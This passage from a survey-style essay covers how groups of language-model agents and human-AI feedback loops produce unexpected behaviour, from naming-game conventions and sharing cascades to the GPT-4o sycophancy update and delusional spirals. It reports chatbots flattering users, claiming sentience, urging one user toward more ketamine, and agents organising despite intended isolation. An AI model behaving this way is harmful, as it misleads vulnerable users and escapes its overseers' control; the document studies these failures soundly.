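α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

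An α of 0 means that B has not pulled A towards B's endpoint, and 1 means that B has pulled A all the way there. For example, with two numbers instead of 384, if *s*_A is (0, 0), *s*_B is (10, 0) and *m* is (3, 4), then α is 0.3. A has moved 30% of the way towards B, and also sideways by 40% of the distance between them.

When models debated themselves, each model's debates ended in a separate region, closer to one another than to any other model's. The pattern was similar when the models had no assigned side and when the researchers repeated some of the debates. This shows that models have characteristic ways of ending a debate, though 20 turns is too short to tell whether longer debates would stay in those regions.

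Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners, with an average α of 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with 0.67. Haiku pulled every partner more than the partner pulled it, although the difference was tiny with a Qwen model. The effect also appeared in the text, where Haiku often commented on the conversation itself and other models did this more when paired with it than when they debated themselves. Some other models, including GPT-4o mini, made their partners more flattering.

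The differences between partners and the changes in the text are better evidence of influence than the size of α. The average sideways movement was about 0.8 of the distance between the two usual endpoints, so most of the change was not towards the partner. Chance can also produce a positive α. If A's usual endpoint happens to be unusually far from B's in one debate, its next endpoint will tend to be closer to B's even if B has no influence.

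Spiritual bliss also occurs in models from other developers, as Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) report in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*. They had two copies of the same model exchange 60 messages, starting with "Hello!", under a prompt that left them free to explore any topic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then assigned each stretch of conversation to one of six phases, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss.

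Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached these phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not. So the pattern is not unique to Anthropic's models, and not all of those models share it. Each model had only a few conversations, and the judge was one of the models that showed the pattern.

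Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than any particular model or prompt, but their results only partly support this. The choice of model clearly matters, since three of the seven models mostly avoided the attractor. The prompt may matter too, because an invitation to explore whatever "calls to you" already sounds a little spiritual.

Nobody has established the cause. The blogger Scott Alexander proposed that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's warmth, so that a small bias builds up over many turns. This would work like the Amazon prices, with a multiplier just above one. But such amplification does not happen in every conversation between models. When Ko and Geiping let copies of a model discuss a controversial topic without assigned sides, their opinions settled at a steady level instead of growing ever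 more extreme. Alexander's idea also does not explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaches the attractor and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly does not.

Researchers could test the idea with the method that Fish and colleagues used on pricing agents. They could make one early reply slightly warmer or cooler, continue the conversation from that point many times, and measure whether the difference grows or fades.

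## Can the behaviour of many AI agents be predicted from one?

When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely, their conversation tends to drift towards spiritual bliss, which testing one copy would not reveal. Some researchers think groups of AI agents have many properties like this. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, define "emergent systemic risk" partly as something that "cannot be observed in single-model evaluations". Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, argue that studying agents or their surroundings in isolation cannot fully explain what a group does. Both papers are theoretical, so they do not establish how often a group behaves in ways that studying one agent would miss.

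Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, used the answers of a single agent to predict what a group of agents would do as posts spread through a social network.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as testing one agent. In an ordinary test, researchers ask a model a question without mentioning other agents. Baumann and Starnini instead told the model what other agents had done and measured how its answer changed.

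### How a convention forms without a leader

Much of the evidence comes from the naming game, in which pairs of players try to pick the same name without conferring. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play it, with every agent in a group running the same language model. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

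Each agent's prompt contained a record of its last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt did not mention a group, and nothing rewarded the group for agreeing.

Still, groups running each of the four models tested settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the models. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. In a version with only two letters, Llama 3.1 repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. A letter that gets slightly ahead by chance therefore enters more agents' memories, so they use it more and the group comes to agree on it.

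Nobody programmed the convention, but its emergence was at least partly predictable. A simple mathematical model of the naming game, which contains no language model, produces much the same shift from disagreement to consensus.

### A biased group of unbiased agents

It was harder to predict which letter the agents would settle on. All ten letters were equally useful and the program shuffled the list every time, but some became the convention much more often than others. This happened even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, which had no detectable preference among the letters when their memories were empty.

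To find the cause, Flint Ashery and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 in a game with only the letters Q and M. With an empty memory, the model chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 attempts, which is consistent with no preference. Its second choice was also balanced overall. On its third choice, it picked M an average of 56.3% of the time across the eight most likely memories.

After a Llama 3.1 agent had played M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, failing both times, it chose M 84.8% of the time. With the two letters swapped throughout this history, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 84.8% of the time, but Llama 3.1 chose it only 45.1% of the time. The bias is in how the model responds to certain histories, so testing an agent with an empty memory doesn't reveal it. As agents gain experience, they favour M a little more, which puts M into other agents' memories, and the group usually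 ends up using it.

These percentages all come from questioning one agent. The simplest test of a single agent did not show the group's bias, but a more thorough test revealed how it began.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded a language model's probability of choosing each of two words for every memory an agent could have. With a memory of five interactions, there are 1,365 possibilities. They then ran the game using a table of these probabilities in place of the model. The results closely matched those of groups that used the real model, and the table made it practical to simulate thousands of agents.

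The simulations showed that interaction can strengthen a preference, create one or reverse it. A single Llama agent preferred the word "straight" to "gay", for example, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Larger groups were also easier to predict. Groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 62.6% of runs at the smallest of four group sizes and in 100% at the largest. In a small group, a few lucky matches early on can decide the result, while in a large one such luck mostly averages out. The size at which the winner became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. (Large Llama groups never agreed at all on two of the eleven word pairs.)

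### Following the majority

In a related experiment, agents have no memory and no points to win. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose between two options, with no reason to prefer either. Let *m* be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. For most models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

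P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. If 60% of the group holds the first opinion, *m* is 0.2. An agent with a β of 3 then chooses that opinion 77% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. With a β of 0.5, the agent chooses it only 55% of the time, so the majority tends to shrink. The threshold between these two behaviours is a β of 1. Full agreement requires a higher β, and the required value rises slowly with the size of the group.

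For most models, β eventually fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that groups of Llama 3 70B agents would in practice stop reaching full agreement beyond about 30 members, and groups of GPT-4o agents beyond about 80. A researcher who measured one agent's response in a group of ten could therefore be quite wrong about how a group of a hundred would behave.

Agents often do prefer one of the options. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, allowed for this by adding a bias *h*:

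P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

An agent with a β of 3 and an *h* of 0.2 chooses its preferred opinion 77% of the time in an evenly divided group, but less than 3% of the time when 90% of the group holds the other opinion. A group of such agents can therefore get stuck on an opinion that its members would not have reached from an even start.

The researchers estimated β and *h* for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. They used these two numbers to calculate which groups could get stuck, and the results matched simulations that started from lopsided groups. They nevertheless conclude that aligning each agent does not guarantee a safe group.

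This is consistent with their successful predictions. Asking an agent for its opinion by itself reveals something about its bias but nothing about how easily a majority sways it, and a prediction needs both. (They call a stuck group "misaligned", but this means only that it holds the opposite opinion to the one it reaches from an even start, not that the opinion is harmful.)

### Tipping a group

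Once a convention exists, a committed minority can sometimes overturn it. Flint Ashery and colleagues started with groups that had agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. If they added too few, the group kept using both letters, but above a critical share, the whole group switched.

The critical share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The 2% figure came from groups of 48 agents, so a single committed agent was enough. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In a well-known experiment with people, the critical share was about 25%.

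De Marzo and colleagues also found that a group can keep its new opinion after the agents that changed it have left. This happened when they added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50. On a question about renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present.

In these experiments, every agent could interact with every other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put the 1,365-memory tables into networks of up to 100,000 agents, most of which could interact with only a few others. In the most uneven network, overturning a typical convention took 3% of agents if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they held the least-connected positions. Well-connected agents take part in far more interactions, so their word reaches more memories.

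The network of contacts can even change which option the agents settle on. When GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he", large groups in which any agent could meet any other always settled on "she". In a network of 100,000 agents with four contacts each, they always settled on "he". The table of responses was the same in both cases, so predicting the result also requires knowing who interacts with whom.

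### Why two in ten differs from twenty in a hundred

Baumann and Starnini found that the network can also change how each agent responds. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents, each deciding whether to share a political post. Every agent ran a small Mistral model with about 7 billion weights. The prompt contained the post, described the agent as a social media user trying to maximise engagement, and gave the number of followed accounts that supported the post. The model had to answer yes or no.

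A few agents, called seeds, shared the post at the start. Whenever more of an agent's contacts had shared it, the program prompted that agent to decide whether to share it too. This repeated until nobody new shared. The result is an information cascade, in which each decision to share can trigger others.

Classic theories of cascades often assume that people respond to the fraction of their contacts who have done something. On that assumption, 2 contacts out of 10 should have the same effect as 20 out of 100. The Mistral agent shared with a probability of at most 0.01 in the first case, and between 0.20 and 0.94 in the second, depending on the post. It did not respond to a fixed number of contacts either:

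| Contacts | Share needed to make sharing more likely than not | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

To predict the cascades, Baumann and Starnini first measured *f*(*m*, *k*), the probability that an agent with *k* contacts shares when *m* of them have. They asked the model 200 times for each combination, with *k* as high as 155. An agent that refuses can be asked again when another contact shares, so the probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have is

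F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

For example, if the probabilities at one, two and three sharing contacts were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the total would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.57.

The next step is to find *q*, the probability that a given contact ends up sharing. Some contacts are seeds, and the others share in response to contacts of their own. If *s* is the fraction of seeds,

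q = s + (1 − s)G(q)

Here *G*(*q*) is the average probability that a contact shares if each of its own other contacts shares with probability *q*. It is calculated from *F* and the number of contacts agents have. One starts with *q* at zero, calculates the right-hand side, puts the result back in and repeats until *q* stops changing. With few seeds, *q* may stall at a low value. Slightly more seeds can take the network past a tipping point, where *q* no longer stalls there and climbs until most of the network has shared.

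The predictions, including the number of seeds needed to tip the network, closely matched full simulations in which the language model made every decision. A post about defunding the police and, to a lesser extent, one about limiting migration spread slightly earlier than predicted.

Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the match is less impressive than it sounds. Their agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measurements covered everything that could affect a decision. But once someone has measured the response, they can calculate an estimate of how far a post will spread in a new network without simulating each agent. Bedau thought the R pentomino had no shortcut of this kind.

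### What goes wrong with an average agent

Simpler measurements did badly, which is the more informative result. Baumann and Starnini averaged the responses for every number of contacts that occurred in a network into one curve that depended only on the fraction of contacts sharing.

In one network, most agents had between three and five contacts, but a few had very many. Agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of the network but 94% of the weight in the average, because the average gave each number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents had it. Agents with many contacts share a post when a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared it, so the average overstated how willing agents were to share overall. It predicted that a tiny number of seeds would set off a huge cascade, but the full simulations needed between 5.6% and 14.7% of agents as seeds, depending on the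 post.

This average was crude. Weighting each number of contacts by how many agents have it is better, but it did not remove the error either. Measuring the response in one large group and applying it to everyone was usually even less accurate.

There is also no simple correction, because the same method predicted too much sharing in one case and too little in another. The second case was a post about gun rights, which spread easily among agents with few contacts. An agent with one sharing contact out of three shared this post with a probability of 0.82, compared with at most 0.23 for the other posts. In a sparse network, the post jumped from 1.6% of agents to 73%, and a prediction based on the average response missed this cascade completely.

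*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) explains when an average is good enough to predict how a group of agents behaves. Itkin replaced the agents in several published simulations with simple formulas fitted to a language model's answers. If all agents react to the same number, such as the inflation rate, their differences mostly cancel out, and the error shrinks with the square root of the group's size. A group four times as large therefore has half the error. If agents react to their own neighbours, part of the error remains however large the group is.

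### Harder cases

Baumann and Starnini tested one small model with one prompt and four posts, and even this took about two million questions per post. Simulating one cascade in a network of 1,000 agents with six contacts each takes at most about 6,000 questions, so the measurements are worthwhile mainly for someone who wants to predict many cascades.

Real agents may also remember earlier events, read one another's arguments and be influenced by who wrote them. A test of a single agent would have to vary each of these. This is possible in the naming game with a short memory and two words, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Agents can also do things that nobody would have thought to test for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves on a shared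 message board, although the company had meant to keep them isolated.

Another approach is to study groups directly. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) recorded over 10,000 groups, typically of 32 agents, that exchanged written messages about mathematics problems or political statements. They fitted a formula similar to De Marzo's to the agents' changes of opinion, and it predicted how agents would change their minds on new questions. This is good evidence that such groups behave in regular ways, but it does not show that one agent's answers would have been enough to predict a group's behaviour, because the formula was fitted to groups.

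*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying the rules of interaction instead, such as who can see whose messages and in what order agents act. Researchers would try to reproduce a group's behaviour from these rules, then change one rule at a time to see which ones matter.

Interaction between agents does not always produce something new. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) describes giving 25 agents a shared canvas. Each agent controlled its own square of 20 by 20 pixels, could see the whole picture, and was told to do something together with the others. The agents each drew an elaborate picture of their own, and no shared pattern appeared. When a class of kindergarten children used the same program, one child drew a house and the rest soon copied it.

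Shared forms did appear after Auber limited how many words an agent could use to describe the canvas and told agents to copy a neighbour if they could not keep to the limit. Auber presents the work as exploratory, with sessions of about an hour and between 9 and 25 agents. Agents told to copy will become more alike, and Auber introduced the two rules together, so it is unclear whether the word limit had any effect of its own.

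## What changes when a person is in the loop?

Baumann and Starnini could ask their agent the same question 200 times, each time as if for the first time. Nobody can do this with a person, because someone who has talked to a chatbot for an hour remembers the conversation, and it affects what they write next.

People and machine-learning systems form feedback loops on different time scales. In a conversation, each reply affects the user's next message within seconds or minutes. Over weeks or months, developers train models on users' ratings, so people's reactions to one version help shape the next. Across a population, predictions can gradually change the behaviour they predict.

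### Bing's long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft was testing a chatbot, internally code-named Sydney, in its search engine, Bing. Some long conversations with the chatbot became very strange. *Bing Unbound* describes how a New York Times reporter asked about its inner desires, and the chatbot declared its love for him and told him that he and his wife did not love each other. The reporter, Kevin Roose, wrote that he could not sleep afterwards, according to GeekWire.

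Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reports that such replies tended to occur in sessions of 15 or more questions, and suggests two causes. A very long chat can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model sometimes reflects the tone of the user's messages. An emotional message can then get an emotional reply, which may provoke another emotional message.

Microsoft announced in a follow-up post that it would limit users to five turns per session and 50 per day. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so most people lost little. But short sessions prevent both confusion and escalation, so Microsoft could not tell from the limit which had caused the trouble. Overall ratings would not have revealed the problem, since 71% of the ratings for Bing's answers in the first week were positive.

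Later research suggests both causes are real. *EUDAIMONIA (2026)* cites findings that models often adopt a user's view under sustained pressure, and that their performance drops by 39% on average when instructions arrive over several turns.

### Delusional spirals

Roose was disturbed by his conversation but did not come to believe what the chatbot told him. In 2025, journalists began reporting cases in which people did. In these cases, called delusional spirals, a chatbot agrees with a user's unlikely idea, the user becomes more confident and says so, and the chatbot agrees again.

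*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office work. Torres had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 such cases.

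*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 users who had reported psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. A Gemini model checked every message for 28 behaviours. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority view of human readers 77.9% of the time, so percentages based on its labels are approximate.

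The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

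After messages that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was also more than twice as long, on average, as after other messages at a similar point. This fits the idea that such messages keep people talking, but users who are already absorbed in a conversation may both write more and be more likely to turn it romantic.

The logs are good evidence of what happens in a spiral, but they cannot show how often spirals occur. The researchers recruited people who had been harmed, excluded logs with no sign of delusions, and had no logs from ordinary users for comparison.

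### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

It is tempting to blame such beliefs on poor reasoning. Chandra and colleagues tested this with a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly. Suppose that vaccines are safe, but the user initially thinks "safe" and "dangerous" are equally likely. Each round of the conversation works as follows:

1. The user voices one of the two opinions. The more strongly she believes an opinion, the more likely she is to voice it.
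2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic (flattering) reply gives whatever evidence best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if this means making it up.
4. The user updates her belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

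Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the opinion it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous and gets a sycophantic reply, her belief rises from 50% to 60%. She is now more likely to say it again, and two more supportive replies take her to 69% and then 77%. Once she has seen twelve more pieces of evidence for the falsehood than against it, she passes 99%, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

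Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every rate of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became convinced of a falsehood. A chatbot that made up evidence at random caused fewer spirals, because its errors did not depend on what the user had said.

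Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but did not solve the problem. Vaccines are safe in this example, but there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two true pieces of evidence suggests they are not. A sycophantic chatbot can therefore usually find a true statement that supports the user's mistaken belief, while an impartial one would report misleading evidence only 40% of the time.

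Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also made them much less vulnerable. But when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, the user could easily detect the flattery.

The simulations show that a spiral does not require lies or bad reasoning, but not that real spirals happen this way. They also leave out an important protection, since the simulated user never talks to anyone else. Torres and Brooks eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but this did not stop them from spiralling.

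### How common are these cases?

Estimates of how often chatbots distort users' view of reality differ partly because they count different things. *Who's in Charge? (2026)* analysed real conversations with Claude and found severe potential for such distortion in 0.076% of them, and evidence that it had occurred in 0.048%. These shares are small, but at the first rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential.

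Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises a study of the medical records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and rarely set off new ones.

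Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers connect this timing with the model's known sycophancy, but many more people were using chatbots by then. The records would also exclude anyone who never sought care or never mentioned a chatbot to a doctor.

Clinicians' impressions conflict. The Vanderbilt team began its study after seeing more patients with delusions about AI. In an article from Harvard University (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous recalls that news reports led him to expect a wave of such patients, but it never came. The evidence so far suggests that serious cases do occur but are rare among psychiatric patients, and chatbots worsen psychosis more often than they start it.

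### The GPT-4o update

The slower loop runs through training, and the best-documented example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

In the update, OpenAI combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

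This can happen without any change to the main signal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. Raising their share to 40% puts the flattering reply ahead, 0.72 to 0.68, and training then makes flattery more likely. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

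The company's tests before the release gave conflicting signals:

- Standard evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not specifically report sycophancy.

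OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well. But the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so it could easily miss a fault that training on thumbs-up ratings had helped to create. A flattering reply can also please people while making them worse off. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, but increased their trust in the AI and their preference for it.

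The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (2025)*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

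OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It does not describe retraining the model without the new reward signal, so we do not know how much of the flattery came from that signal rather than the other changes. The company also reports that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that this happened generally.

### When predictions change what they predict

A system can also affect people who never talk to it. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions that influence their own target "performative".

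Developers often respond to changing behaviour by retraining their model on newer data. Suppose that a video service predicts how many videos people will watch each week, and recommends more videos when the prediction is higher. If the prediction is *p*, average viewing is

10 + 0.5p

The first model, trained before there were any recommendations, predicts 10 videos. People then watch 15, so the retrained model predicts 15. This raises viewing to 17.5, which becomes the next prediction. Each retraining halves the distance between the prediction and 20. A prediction of 20 is correct, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, since retraining no longer changes the model.

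If the factor is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the predictions go from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and grow without limit, for the same reason that the prices of the book about flies kept rising. Predictions can also discourage the behaviour they predict, as when drivers avoid a road because an app has forecast a traffic jam. In a simple example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. Repeated retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

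They also proved a general condition. Retraining settles at a single stable point if

ε × β/γ < 1

ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. If the video example uses squared error as its loss, β/γ is 1, so the condition only requires a factor below one. If any of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

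A stable model is not always the best one, even by the developer's own measure. Suppose that a group of loan applicants would default 60% of the time if the bank predicted a risk of 50%, and that each further five points of predicted risk adds one point to the default rate. Retraining settles at a prediction of 62.5%, which matches the resulting default rate. But a prediction of about 67% would give a slightly smaller average squared error, because it would raise the default rate to about 63%, and outcomes are easier to predict when their rate is further from 50%. Both predictions leave the applicants worse off than a prediction of 50% would.

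The gap can be much larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber (2021)* describes cases in which methods for finding a stable point end up at the model with the greatest possible error. Developers can make retraining more gradual by adding a penalty that prevents large jumps, one of the methods that *When Predictions Shape Reality (2026)* surveys. This may help the model settle, but it does not make the stable point a good one.

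These results come from mathematical models, so they do not show how strong the effect is for any real bank or video service, but they do show why it would be hard to notice. An analyst who examined the bank's latest data would find that the predictions matched the outcomes, with no sign that the predictions had raised the default rate. To discover this, the bank would have to vary its interest rates deliberately and see how the default rate changed.

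### People and AI amplifying each other's biases

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether a small human bias could grow as it passed through an AI system and back to people. They showed 50 people sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

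The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets. To find out why the bias had grown, they trained the network on other labels. When the labels were accurate except for a 3-point bias towards "sad", the network reproduced the 3-point bias. When the labels were random with the same bias, it answered "sad" every time. If nothing in a picture helps predict the label, the best guess is always the more common label. People's answers in this task were inconsistent, so the network relied partly on their bias.

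New participants then judged 300 sets of faces. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Over six blocks of trials, the share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% to 61%. Participants gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying.

In a comparison condition, people took the network's place. They studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets, and they answered "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group. Participants who saw these people's answers did not become more biased. To separate the effect of the answers from people's attitude to AI, the researchers also misled some participants about where the answers came from:

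| Actual source | What participants were told | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | No significant change | No significant change |

The AI's influence therefore came partly from its more biased answers and partly from being labelled an AI. When participants knew whether the source was an AI or a person, they changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with an AI but only 11% of disagreements with a person.

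AI can also improve people's judgement. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points made them overestimate slightly too. The two algorithms changed people's judgements by equal amounts, but participants believed that the accurate one had influenced them more.

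A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants had to pick which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing some of these pictures and 38% of the time afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

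The comparisons make a strong case that biased AI can make people more biased, at least for the length of an experiment. Glickman and Sharot do not know how long the effect lasts. They describe a snowball effect, but they did not train another network on the answers of people influenced by the first, so they have not tested whether the bias would keep growing over several rounds or level off like the video predictions.

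### Why it is not enough to rerun one side

When two programs set prices, researchers can return both to an early round, change one sentence and see what happens. If a person replaces one of the programs, researchers can at best rerun the other, because they can't return the person to that earlier round.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tried this with 589 stretches of conversation, averaging about 19 messages each, from 18 people who had experienced delusions. For each user message, they gave a model the original conversation up to that point and recorded its reply. They left that reply out when they moved on to the next message in the original transcript.

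Even the model's replies were hard to reproduce. About 64% of the original replies came from GPT-4o, but when the researchers reran GPT-4o, the rate of delusional behaviour was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the originals. The researchers had chosen these conversations for being harmful, so new replies would probably be milder even from an identical system. The original chats may also have used a different version of the model, a different system prompt or memories from earlier conversations.

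A longer conversation history can also make a model's responses worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, a model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time after the researchers added another 350 earlier messages before the conversation. A test that starts with a blank conversation, or includes only the last few messages, could therefore miss much of the problem.

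GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, with a rate of delusional behaviour of 15.6%. We cannot tell from this how many of the spirals it would have prevented, because the later messages in the transcript are responses to things GPT-5.4 never wrote. If it had questioned a user's theory at the third message, the user might have reconsidered, argued or switched to another chatbot.

The person's side of a conversation cannot be rerun. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, report the case of a 26-year-old woman who developed psychosis while using a chatbot. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, reports that she was short of sleep and hoped the chatbot could digitally resurrect her dead brother. The chatbot assured her that she was not crazy. A chat log can show whether an idea appeared first in her messages or in the chatbot's,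 but not whether she would have become ill without the chatbot.

Researchers can replace the person with a language model and rerun both sides as often as they like, but they then need evidence that real people would react the same way. Or they can randomly assign people to different conditions, as Glickman and Sharot did. They can then measure the average effect of a biased AI on a group, but they cannot tell which participants would have given the same answers without the AI's influence.

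## When is an unexpected output a discovery?

Most of the surprises so far have been unwelcome, but some are worth keeping. To count as a discovery, an output must be new and useful to people who know the subject, even if its only use is to settle a question. It must also pass a check that doesn't depend on how it was made.

The check matters because a discovery and a fault can look the same at first. Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which artificial evolution produced a set of rules that seemed too short to do its job. The researchers suspected that the rules exploited a loophole, as in specification gaming, but the rules passed a test on every possible input. They could be so short because the software that ran them did part of the work.

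An output can pass a check without anyone being able to explain it. People can often confirm that a device works or that a theorem is true well before they understand why.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes an experiment that he first reported in 1996. He wanted a circuit that could tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used an evolutionary algorithm to configure 100 cells of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software.

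The circuit had no clock and no outside components to time the tones. Each cell passed on a signal in a few nanoseconds, while a single cycle of the tones lasted at least a tenth of a millisecond. Many people thought the task was impossible.

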